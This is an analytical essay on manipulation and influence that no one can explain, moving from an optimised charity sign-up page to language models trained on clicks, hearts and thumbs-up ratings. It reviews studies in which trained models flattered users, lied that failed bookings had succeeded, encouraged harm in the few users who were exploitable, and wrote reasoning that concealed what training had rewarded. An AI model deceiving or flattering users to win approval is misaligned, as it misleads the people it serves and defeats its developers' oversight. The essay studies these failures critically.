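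How far such a right extends is a separate question. The charity can tell a donor what it tested, what it measured and what she agreed to. It can't tell her why the layout affected her, but human fundraisers often can't explain such effects either. Mills and Sætra mention the right in European data protection law to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but information about how a machine decides doesn't explain why its output affects a reader.

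The case for a right to a psychological explanation is stronger when people can't easily avoid an influence and have a lot to lose. If a government form led thousands of eligible people to abandon their claims for disability benefits, it would be disgraceful for the government to answer, "We don't know why, but it reduced applications." Mills and Sætra suggest that practitioners ask whether they could predict and explain how a random person will be nudged, whether that person could go their own way, and what recourse the person would have. A restaurant that can't explain how its menus influence customers might still have good answers to the questions about choice and recourse.

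### What a successful test leaves unknown

Even if ignorance of the mechanism wrongs nobody, it may leave an operator without good grounds for using an influence. Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *Why Behavioural Policy Needs Mechanistic Evidence*, makes this argument about government policies that use psychology to change behaviour. Without enough evidence of the mechanism, Grüne-Yanoff argues, officials often can't tell whether a policy will work where they want to use it, be robust, have a lasting effect or make people better off. Officials who lack such evidence should therefore not call their policies "evidence-based".

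One of Grüne-Yanoff's examples, which Marchionni and Reijula (2018), in *What is mechanistic evidence, and why do we need it*, discuss in detail, is the default effect. People tend to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing, such as a pension plan that their employer has chosen. Researchers have proposed at least three explanations:

- Making an active choice takes effort, especially for people who are unsure what they want.
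- People read the default as a recommendation.
- People treat the default as their starting point and give more weight to what they would lose by leaving it than to what they would gain.

Each explanation leads to different predictions. If employees stay in a pension plan to avoid the effort of choosing, the effect may fade once they have lived on a smaller salary and found they would rather have the money now. If they take the default as advice, the default may fail with people who distrust the employer. A trial that measured only enrolment in the first month wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

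The charity's sign-up figures leave the same kinds of question open:

| Question | Clearer terms | Misread monthly gift | Eye-catching feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the design work for another charity? | Yes, if its old terms were confusing | Yes, if it asks for monthly gifts | Probably |
| Would it survive small changes to the page? | Yes, if the terms stay clear | No, if someone prints "monthly" in bold | No, if other features become just as bright |
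| Will the extra donors keep giving? | Probably | Many will cancel when they notice | Only if they wanted to give |
| Is the page good for donors? | Probably | Not for those who can't afford it | Unclear |

Marchionni and Reijula agree that such information matters, but reject the idea that evidence about mechanisms is a special kind that experiments can't provide. They treat it as evidence about what makes a difference at steps along the causal path between a policy and its result. An ordinary policy trial might randomly assign neighbourhoods to stricter policing of minor offences. A "mechanism experiment" might instead test one step along that path, by varying visible signs of disorder, such as broken windows, to see whether they encourage serious crime.

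A detail of the mechanism matters only if it helps predict whether the effect will hold when conditions change. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a successful programme against child malnutrition taught mothers about diet. A similar programme in Bangladesh failed, partly because it taught mothers in places where mothers-in-law often decided what children ate. Officials could have avoided this mistake if they had known that the programme depended on who controlled the children's food. They didn't need a full account of how mothers learn or what happens in their brains. Officials can likewise ignore which bank holds people's savings if it makes no difference to the effect.

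This makes the demand for an explanation more reasonable, but also weaker. An operator can sometimes find out whether an effect will hold without learning much about the mechanism. The charity could test the page on a second website, check after a year whether donors are still giving, and ask them whether they are happy with their decision. If all the results were good, it would have fair grounds for using the page in those settings, whatever made it work. Marchionni and Reijula discuss only whether a policy will work elsewhere, and leave aside Grüne-Yanoff's argument that evidence of mechanisms is also needed to judge whether the policy makes people better off.

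People who don't know why an influence works can still justify using it, but only for the conditions and outcomes that someone has measured. The charity has measured sign-ups on one website. It has good reason to expect more sign-ups there in the near future, but hardly any reason to say that the page is good for donors or to recommend it to other charities.

Operators can't fill this gap by putting an influence in a familiar category. *The relevance of mechanisms and mechanistic knowledge for behavioural interventions* (Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Nuotio, 2024) reviews research on changing household energy use and finds that researchers usually classify interventions by what people receive. But interventions of the same type can work through quite different mechanisms, and different types can share a mechanism. The charity therefore learns little about its page by calling it a redesign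 or noting that redesigns have worked well for others.

### When an influence needs repair

Schmauder and colleagues approach the problem through a dispute about economics. In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by how accurately it predicts, whether or not its assumptions are realistic. The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied by comparing judging a theory to buying a used car. A test drive shows how the car runs on one day, but a sensible buyer also wants a mechanic to look under the hood, because the car will have to run in other conditions and will eventually need repairs.

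Schmauder and colleagues apply this to nudges that a machine has found. If a successful nudge has a bad side effect and nobody knows why it works, the operator can only abandon it or add another nudge to counteract it. An operator who understands the mechanism may be able to fix the nudge instead.

Their example is a policy that automatically gives people moving house a contract with a green energy supplier, which they can then cancel. It increases the use of green energy, but the people who keep the contract tend to be poorer than those who switch to a cheaper, dirtier one, so poorer households pay more of the cost of dealing with climate change. The number of green contracts could be the same whether people keep them because they see them as a recommendation or because they are too busy to compare suppliers. In the first case, officials might investigate why richer households ignore the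 advice. In the second, they might do better to drop the default and give everyone time to make a real choice.

This is a strong argument for trying to understand an influence, but the comparison with a car is limited. Mechanics can inspect a used car because engineers already understand engines, whereas no expert knows what to look for in an influence that is unexplained in the strict sense. For this reason, Schmauder and colleagues want psychologists and cognitive scientists to monitor what such systems do to people. They argue that listing the known biases a system exploits isn't enough, since it may also exploit one that nobody has described.

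Such research can take a long time. The psychology behind Dezfouli and colleagues' reward schedule is still unsettled six years after the experiment, despite later work by George and colleagues. Forbidding every influence until someone has explained it would therefore rule out some useful ones for years, including perhaps the best vaccine reminders. A buyer might reasonably accept a car with a sealed engine if thousands of others had driven the same model for years without trouble, but the charity's page has no such record.

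### Why selection is a reason for suspicion

The way the charity found its page is another reason for caution, because a search that keeps whatever gets the most sign-ups will tend to keep pages that exploit people's mistakes as well as pages that inform them well. A simple model shows how much of each to expect.

Let a page's response R be the sum of two parts:

R = H + E.

H is honest merit, the response a page gets by giving people good reasons or helping them to understand. E is exploitation, the response it gets from mistakes and other weaknesses. Zero stands for the average candidate on each scale. Suppose that H and E are independent and normally distributed, which means that each follows a bell curve and a page's position on one gives no information about its position on the other. If the program keeps the page with the highest response, then on average

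E of the winner = R of the winner × var(E) / (var(H) + var(E)),

where var, the variance, is the square of the spread (the standard deviation). A high response is evidence of both high H and high E, and the formula divides the credit according to how much each of them varies among the candidates.

The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If H and E both have a spread of 1, the spread of R is √2, or about 1.41. The winner's response then averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6, with half coming from H and half from E. If E has a spread of 2, the spread of R is √5, or about 2.24, and the winner's response averages about 7.2, with four-fifths coming from exploitation. The table gives the averages for these two cases and for a smaller search, with the spread of H always 1.

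| Candidates | Spread of E | Winner's response | Honest merit H | Exploitation E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

In this model, a larger search increases the amount of exploitation in the winner but not its share. The winner also has less honest merit than it would if the charity could measure H directly. Choosing the best of 1,000 pages by H would give an average H of 3.2 and an average E of zero.

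The suspicion arises because the charity chose the page based on how people responded to it, not only because the charity doesn't know why the page works. If it had picked one of the 1,000 pages at random, it might have understood that page just as poorly, but the page's expected E would be zero. Ignorance matters because, without knowing why the page works, the charity cannot show that the suspicion is mistaken in its case.

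None of this shows how any particular winner works. With equal spreads, 95% of winners with a response of 4.6 will have an E between about 0.9 and 3.7. Two winning pages with the same response might therefore succeed for different reasons, one mostly because its terms are clear and the other mostly because it confuses people. E is also relative to the average candidate, so a page can score well above average on exploitation and still mislead few people if all the candidates are fairly honest.

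The assumptions are uncertain too. The charity can't work out the spreads of H and E from its sign-up figures, because those record only the total. If the staff let the program change nothing that could mislead or pressure anyone, the spread of E might be close to zero, leaving little exploitation to select. H and E may not be independent, since a page with clearer terms is usually harder to misread. There may also be a limit to how clear a page can become, and if so, the last improvements from a very large search would come mainly from exploitation.

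## What training on human responses selects for

The charity's staff can at least list every difference between the old page and the new one, but developers who train a language model on people's responses have no such list. They record how people react to the model's replies, then adjust billions of numbers inside the model so that later replies get more of the reactions the developers want. The trained model can write something new for every user, and nobody can tell from those numbers what makes its replies more effective.

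### Turning responses into a score

Human response data are records of what people did or said after receiving an output, such as clicks, watch time, ratings and comparisons. To train a model on these records, developers first need a way to score each new output.

If the response is a yes or no, developers can train a second model to predict how likely a yes is. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so the researchers assembled a million examples in which 10% had one. Their second model estimated the chance of a heart from up to ten turns of conversation and a reply. A video site can use the same method to predict minutes watched instead of a probability.

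Many developers prefer comparisons, in which a person sees two replies and picks the better one. Comparisons can also come from clicks. Facebook advertisers often run several texts with the same picture and targeting, so Jiang and colleagues paired these texts and marked the one in each pair with the higher click rate as preferred. They also tried a model that predicted click rates directly, but it was worse at ranking similar ads.

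A model that learns to score outputs from such data is called a reward model. The usual formula for comparisons comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. If r(x, A) is the score of reply A to prompt x, then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]).

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a reply's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over all the choices. For a pair in which people chose A, a one-point lead for A adds 0.31 to the total, and a one-point lead for B adds 1.31.

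Only the difference between two scores matters, since adding ten points to both would not change any prediction. A high score therefore means that people would probably prefer the reply to others, not that it is good by any fixed standard. The score also combines every reason people had for choosing. If some people preferred one reply because it was clearer and others because it praised them, both groups raise its score.

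### The training objective

The developers then train the language model itself. It writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀).

The first term is the average score of the replies y that the model π writes. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀. For each prompt,

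KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible replies. This is zero if the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The number β sets how much the drift costs. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for replies fairly similar to those it was trained on. Jiang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for length, because their model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long.

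Apart from these penalties, the objective contains only predicted responses. If developers want the model to be accurate or to give people good reasons, they need to add that to the objective or hope that people's responses already reward it.

### The same response as evidence and as target

Developers treat a human response as evidence that an output was good, and they also train the model to elicit more responses like it. An invented example shows how this training can make the responses unreliable as evidence.

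A chatbot advises people on their business plans, and gives three kinds of reply. Of its replies before training, 70% are sound, 28% are plainly written bad advice, and 2% are bad advice wrapped in flattery. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the sound replies, 20% of the plain bad ones and 80% of the flattering ones. Suppose the reward model predicts these rates perfectly and uses them as scores. The model that maximises the objective then gives each reply a probability proportional to

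π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

A smaller β allows the model to drift further. The table shows the results.

| Training | Sound | Plain bad | Flattering bad | Thumbs-up rate | Sound replies among those with a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 28% | 2% | 49% | 85% |
| β = 0.2 | 88% | 5% | 7% | 59% | 89% |
| β = 0.1 | 82% | 1% | 17% | 63% | 78% |
| β = 0.05 | 39% | 0% | 61% | 72% | 32% |

Before training, a thumbs-up raises the chance that a reply is sound from 70% to 85%. Light training improves the advice, mainly by removing the plain bad replies. With heavier training, flattering replies dominate, and a thumbs-up lowers the chance that the advice is sound from 39% to 32%. The thumbs-up rate rises at every step, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the advice kept improving.

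Training on human responses can produce unexplained influence, because every number in the table would be the same if the third kind succeeded through a turn of phrase nobody had noticed.

Over time, a system can also change the people whose responses it learns from. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of a recommender that leads users into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already spent so much time on it. The paper adds that training for longer-term results gives a system more such opportunities. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a related danger, "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want in a commercially or politically useful direction and then appears to be serving their wishes. By then, even a sincere response is weak evidence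 of what users would have wanted without the system.

### Simulated users with a known weakness

An early warning came from simulations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. They chose four settings where they expected trouble: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

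In the booking setting, the tool returned an error that users could not see. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted to hear that these were fine. The original model had shown almost no harmful behaviour in most settings, but it appeared within a few rounds of training.

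Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable. The model learned to encourage those users and kept giving the others appropriate advice. It still did this when the researchers left out descriptions of users as gullible. This model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour sometimes disguised it. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them. The researchers also had the therapy model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good, so its written reasoning did not reliably show what the training had rewarded.

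The researchers could explain why these influences worked, because they had written the weaknesses into the simulation. No real users took part, so the study can't show how common such weaknesses are. It does show that training can find a weakness in a small minority without anyone pointing it out, and that average scores can hide the result.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A real case came five months later, on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

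OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the training data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

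Before the release, the usual offline tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' responses. As in the business-advice example, these results were weak evidence that the update was good. The A/B test measured ratings, preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on it.

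Users and OpenAI recognised the flattery within a few days. How much each change contributed to it is less clear, and OpenAI calls its account an early assessment. The ratings also do not show what people were approving of. Some may have believed the praise, some may have enjoyed it without believing it, and some may have taken confident agreement as a sign of competence. The same thumbs-up would be recorded in each case, even though only some of these users were making a mistake.

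Definitions of the problem can miss some of this variety. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it, which researchers can measure. But a model can encourage someone's anger without endorsing a false belief, so it could pass a test based on this definition and still do some of what the update did.

### Hearts and long conversations

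Han and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The rate of hearts was 9.7% higher with a weight of 0.1 than with no weight, and 28% higher with a weight of 0.3. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

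With too much weight on hearts, the model also began repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Once someone points this out, it is easy to explain: people often add a heart when a conversation ends warmly, so a warm farewell is a simple way to get one. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just turned them down.

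Meta has since published a much longer record, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the social chatbots that people use on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers compare their work to climbing an unknown landscape in which height stands for engagement. Paid annotators supplied the main reward by choosing the more engaging of two replies. The researchers also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used the predictions to select training examples. They consider it still an open question how to use such signals directly in reinforcement learning.

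After the public launch, seven of eight new versions increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much they used them, among those who used them at all. The exception was version 12, which reduced the amount of use by 2.9% even though the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of conversations drawn from user traffic. Emoji use had risen sharply. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

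Version 12's reward model predicted approval that users did not give, and an A/B test exposed the mistake. Users did approve of the GPT-4o update, at least at first, but their approval was misleading. Testing on real users can therefore catch a reward model that predicts approval badly, but it may miss that approval is a bad goal to train for.

Nie and colleagues can explain part of their results. For instance, letting the chatbots send pictures unprompted increased regular use by about 2.1%. They also tracked emojis, stock phrases, length and tone, and found that the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. But many of their other experiments compare training methods, which helps a developer keep people talking without showing why they want to. Someone may keep talking to a chatbot because it is fun, because they are lonely or because they find it hard to stop.

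Recording more kinds of response narrows the question a little. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours instead of one overall reaction, so that developers can see which behaviour a model is exploiting and discourage it. This would show, for example, that a gain came from longer sessions, but a long session can also have more than one cause.

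### Ads that attract more clicks

The Facebook ad study comes closest to the charity's situation. Jiang and colleagues tested their click-trained model for ten weeks on 34,849 American advertisers, who could choose among the texts it suggested, edit them or ignore them. Half received suggestions from this model and half from one that imitated curated ads. The click rate was about 3.3% with the click-trained model and 3.1% with the other, a difference of two clicks per 1,000 views. Given the reported standard error, the relative gain could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 13%.

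The wording may explain only part of the gain. Advertisers with the click-trained model created 19.9 versions of their ads on average, compared with 16.8 in the other group. Facebook favours the versions that do best, so having more versions to choose from could raise the click rate even if the typical text were no better.

The study's main text does not identify which features of the wording attracted the extra clicks, or what readers made of them. Unlike flattery or a burst of emojis, this influence has no name. The new texts might have described the product more clearly, aroused curiosity that the product then disappointed, or prompted people to click without much thought. Clicks alone don't show which of these happened, and Jiang and colleagues note that clicks are a stand-in for sales, which are what advertisers ultimately want.

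### Competing for buyers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition for an audience makes models less honest. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each task, they used 1,024 real products, candidates or news stories for training and another 1,024 for testing. A version of GPT-4o simulated an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two texts and explained their choices. One method trained the model only on the text that the majority preferred. The other also trained it to predict the audience's explanations.

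El and Zou then had GPT-4o flag harmful content. The table gives their results for the second method.

| Model and task | Flagged as | Before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | +40% |
| Llama, sales | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% |
| Qwen, elections | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | +27% |
| Llama, elections | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% | +26% |
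| Qwen, social media | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% |
| Llama, social media | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% | −29% |

The largest percentage increase starts from a very low base, and in one case disinformation fell. The increases are still worrying because both models had instructions to stay truthful. Training on the audience's explanations didn't prevent the increases.

When El and Zou showed real people pairs of sales pitches, people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. False claims can explain very little of this preference. Training raised the share of pitches that misrepresented the product by about 0.3 percentage points, so even if every additional one had turned a loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 6.2 points above an even split. The check for misrepresentation may have missed vague boasts such as "high-quality materials",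 and these may have helped a little. But El and Zou don't explain most of what made the trained model's pitches more attractive.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained models to change people's minds. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to an AI. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much people's opinions would change. In later conversations, the AI generated at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

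With open-source models, this selection increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Training models to imitate 9,000 persuasive conversations raised that share by 4.89 points but didn't measurably increase persuasion. So training on successful examples doesn't always reduce accuracy.

The persuasive conversations contained a lot of checkable claims. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive, so falsehood doesn't seem to have been what persuaded people.

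The extra claims leave much of the reward model's effect unexplained. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, and selecting replies added 1.15 claims per conversation. At that rate, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point effect. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from comparing different instructions to the models. Even where the number of claims predicts persuasion, it is unclear whether people weighed the claims, which would be close to rational persuasion, or were simply impressed by how many there were.

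What training selects for also depends on which human response it uses. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) analyses 1.17 million answers from three online platforms. When researchers asked language models to write more engaging answers, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. But the real answers with high engagement differed from the others more in emotion and expressive style, and engagement had a weak negative association with explicit reasoning. These are correlations, and Hackenburg and colleagues studied paid participants in long conversations, so the two findings are compatible. Still, training a model on engagement might produce one that gives people fewer reasons, whereas training for changes of opinion produced one that gave more reasons, but of lower quality.

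### The case for using people's responses

Developers still have a good argument for using response data, because the alternatives may be worse. Han and colleagues note that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities. A developer who ignored users' reactions would often be relying on someone else's opinion instead. Responses also reveal obvious failures. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Similarly, an honest charity might never learn that its terms confuse people if it did not track where they leave the page.

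Nie and colleagues' project gives some support to this argument. Between the first version and the fifteenth, unnecessary refusals in their tests on user conversations fell from more than 20% to under 5%. People who ask a harmless question presumably want an answer. Their evidence included annotators' judgements as well as users' reactions, so the improvement is better support for learning from people in general than for maximising clicks.

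Annotators can be manipulated too. Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and others in which training on annotators' feedback led models to mislead them about factual and coding questions. But a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses as it can to a user's.

Han and colleagues defend hearts as a measure of satisfaction by showing that they predict whether people come back. When the share of hearts on someone's first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. But coming back is another response, and a flattering or habit-forming chatbot could increase it as well. The finding therefore doesn't show that either hearts or retention measures what users would want if they were better informed.

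So responses can be the best evidence available and still be a poor thing to maximise. In the business-advice example, training on thumbs-ups improved the advice at first and ruined it later. The reward model predicted users' reactions perfectly throughout, so to prevent this the developer would have needed some other evidence about whether the advice was sound.

### What the philosophical views imply about the objective

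On most intention views, a developer who chooses thumbs-ups as a reward isn't manipulating anyone, because the developer wants approval and has no particular wish to flatter people. The verdict could change if the developer recognised the flattery and kept it for the ratings, just as the verdict on the charity changed after its phone calls.

Pepp and colleagues' functional account applies more to the habits a model learns than to its training objective. On this account, a habit of flattery would be manipulative if it survived training because it won thumbs-ups by bypassing people's rational decision-making. The same objective may also preserve innocent habits in the same model, such as explaining things clearly.

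On views based on the target's reasoning, a training objective manipulates nobody until a model's output reaches someone. The risk then depends on how far people's immediate responses differ from what they would endorse with better information. The difference was extreme in the booking simulation, where users approved of a booking that did not exist. There may be no difference when someone gives a thumbs-up to a correct answer that she understands. On Noggle's and Tarsney's accounts, the risk of training on responses therefore varies by subject and is greatest where people can't check what they are told.

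On the hidden-influence view, it matters how developers collect the data. Someone who presses a thumbs-up button knows that she is giving an opinion, but someone who answers a chatbot within ten minutes may not know that her message could count in its favour. Developers can tell her this, but her approval wouldn't settle the matter, for the same reason that accepting an optimised consent screen doesn't.

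The indifference view provides the strongest objection to the objective itself, since a reward based only on predicted responses doesn't depend on whether people receive reasons. Real objectives often combine several goals. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and preferred the version with fewer hearts because it lost less helpfulness, which is some evidence of care. But they trained for each goal on a separate set of prompts, so a reply to the prompts for hearts could earn its reward without giving anyone a reason.

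Training on human responses isn't always careless. A developer who uses them as one signal among several, and checks for how they mislead, is taking reasonable account of what users think. The choice becomes careless when a developer knows that responses can reward flattery or falsehood and has no independent way to detect it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before its update and had another reward signal to restrain it, but had no test of whether that signal was working. Marcia Baron's idea of recklessness fits that failure better than indifference does. After the findings published in 2024 and 2025, a developer who made the same choice could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

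The defence of response data would give almost no help to a political campaign that trained a model on changes of opinion. A thumbs-up is at least some evidence that a person found a reply useful, but a voter's change of mind is no evidence that the argument was good or that the voter wanted to be persuaded.

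## How to judge and limit influence without knowing how it works

A developer who suspects that training has taught a model to manipulate people can search its conversations for guilt trips, false deadlines and other familiar tactics. Many current tests work this way, but they can miss an influence that has no name, such as whatever drew extra clicks to the ads that Jiang and colleagues tested.

### Tests that look for named tactics

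Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, tested 13 language models for 15 strategies, which they sorted into three groups:

- Strategies that distort information, such as fabrication, false claims of authority and deliberate vagueness.
- Strategies that work on feelings, such as flattery, false urgency and emotional blackmail.
- Strategies that hide an aim, such as bluffing or pretending to give way.

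In each of 1,000 scenarios, the tested model advised a simulated user for four turns. A judge model then read the conversation, including the tested model's written reasoning, and scored every strategy from 0 to 10. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of 150. Flattering feedback was among the most common strategies in the 13,000 conversations, and outright denial of facts never appeared.

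The simulated users resisted less when the total score was higher, with a correlation of −0.89. The correlation is based on 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, and no real people took part. If a model found a phrase that made people agree with it but fitted none of the 15 definitions, the phrase would add nothing to the model's score, however well it worked.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) introduced the PUPPET taxonomy, which depends less on a list. Its criteria for identifying manipulation are how well hidden the influence is, whether it exploits a weakness, and whether it adapts to the individual. Separate criteria concern whether the manipulation is wrong, including who benefits, how vulnerable the user is and whether the user can undo the result. An influence needn't have all these features to count, so a chatbot with a hidden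 commercial aim could qualify even if nobody recognised its tactics.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether tactic detectors can identify when people change their minds. They had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, which in most conditions was secretly steering them. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then ran detectors from earlier studies on the transcripts. The detectors' labels for manipulation and deception hardly correlated with the size of the change in belief (−0.02 to 0.04). A general rating of persuasiveness had the highest correlation, 0.14, which is still very weak.

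These results mean that a report that finds no manipulative tactics gives little assurance about a model's effect on people. They don't make the detectors useless, because a detector can correctly identify a tactic that failed, and people can change their minds for good reasons.

Even named tactics are hard to identify. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), two researchers independently labeled 100 chatbot replies for such tactics. Their agreement scored between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels scored no higher than 0.11 against either researcher's.

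### Google DeepMind's evaluation

In a much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured tactics and their effects separately. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They think the process itself is harmful whenever someone attempts manipulation, and they distinguish this harm from any that results when the attempt succeeds.

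The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and rated their opinion from 0 to 100. A third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to promote one side. One version of the instructions also required manipulative tactics, and the other prohibited deceiving people or inventing information.

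Afterwards participants rated their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a donation or a trial of the supplement. The petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers told participants at the end. For the policy conversations, a judge model also counted replies that contained any of eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and social pressure.

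The version with instructions to manipulate used a listed tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other. Yet both versions were about equally good at changing people's opinions on policy, and both did better than the cards. The results differed by subject:

- On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions people already leaned towards. It was no better at reversing opinions or getting people to invest their bonus.
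- On supplements, the manipulative version reversed more opinions than either the cards or the other version. The version without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions.

The frequency of manipulative behaviour did not consistently predict its success. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging outsiders and sowing doubt about a person's surroundings were associated with more. The chatbot may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, so these correlations don't show that fear backfires.

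Akbulut and colleagues' definition includes both a deliberate aim and damage to the target's reasoning, but neither of their measurements captures both. Counting tactics shows what the chatbot tried. Measuring changes in opinion can't distinguish someone who learned a relevant fact from someone who panicked, which is why they call this second measure *persuasive* efficacy. To tell the two apart, they would also need to know what people would have concluded with better information.

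### Four tests that need no mechanism

The charity could collect that missing evidence for its sign-up page with the following tests. None of them requires knowing why the new page gets more sign-ups.

The most direct test compares people's choices with those they would make with full information and enough time. Tarsney suggests evaluating AI systems this way, under conditions as close to these semi-ideal ones as researchers can manage. The charity could show each page to 10,000 visitors and, before taking any money, send everyone who signs up a plain summary with a link to its accounts. The summary would explain that the gift is 10 dollars a month, or 120 dollars a year, until the donor cancels. Donors would have a week to confirm. The table gives invented results for two of the possible explanations.

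| | Old page | New page, if its terms are clearer | New page, if people misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed up | 400 | 520 | 520 |
| Confirmed | 380 | 500 | 385 |

If the terms are clearer, the new page still has 120 more donors than the old one after a week. If people misread the terms, the lead falls to 5 donors, which could easily be luck, since chance typically moves such a difference by about 27.

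Some donors will forget to confirm, but that should affect both pages, so the charity can still compare them. Others may confirm only because they don't want to go back on a decision, which would hide a problem. The test also misses people who left because the layout confused them, so the charity should interview some of them too. And it mustn't choose the summary's wording to get more people to confirm, or the summary would have the same defect as the optimised consent screen.

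A disclosure test shows whether an effect depends on people being unaware of the influence. The charity could show half the visitors to each page a notice explaining that it designs its pages to get as many sign-ups as possible and doesn't always know why a design works. If the notice reduces sign-ups equally on both pages, it has probably just put people off. If it mainly reduces the new page's lead, that lead depended on visitors not knowing this.

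Smith and colleagues tested warnings with 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM flagged manipulative replies, explained the tactics and revealed the aim. The beliefs of people who saw these warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than the beliefs of those who didn't. But DISARM got its labels from the chatbot's own plans, which named the tactic before each reply, and the charity has no such plan. Every participant also had a manipulative adviser, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings would have made people reject good advice too.

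As with disclosed defaults, an effect that survives disclosure may still be objectionable.

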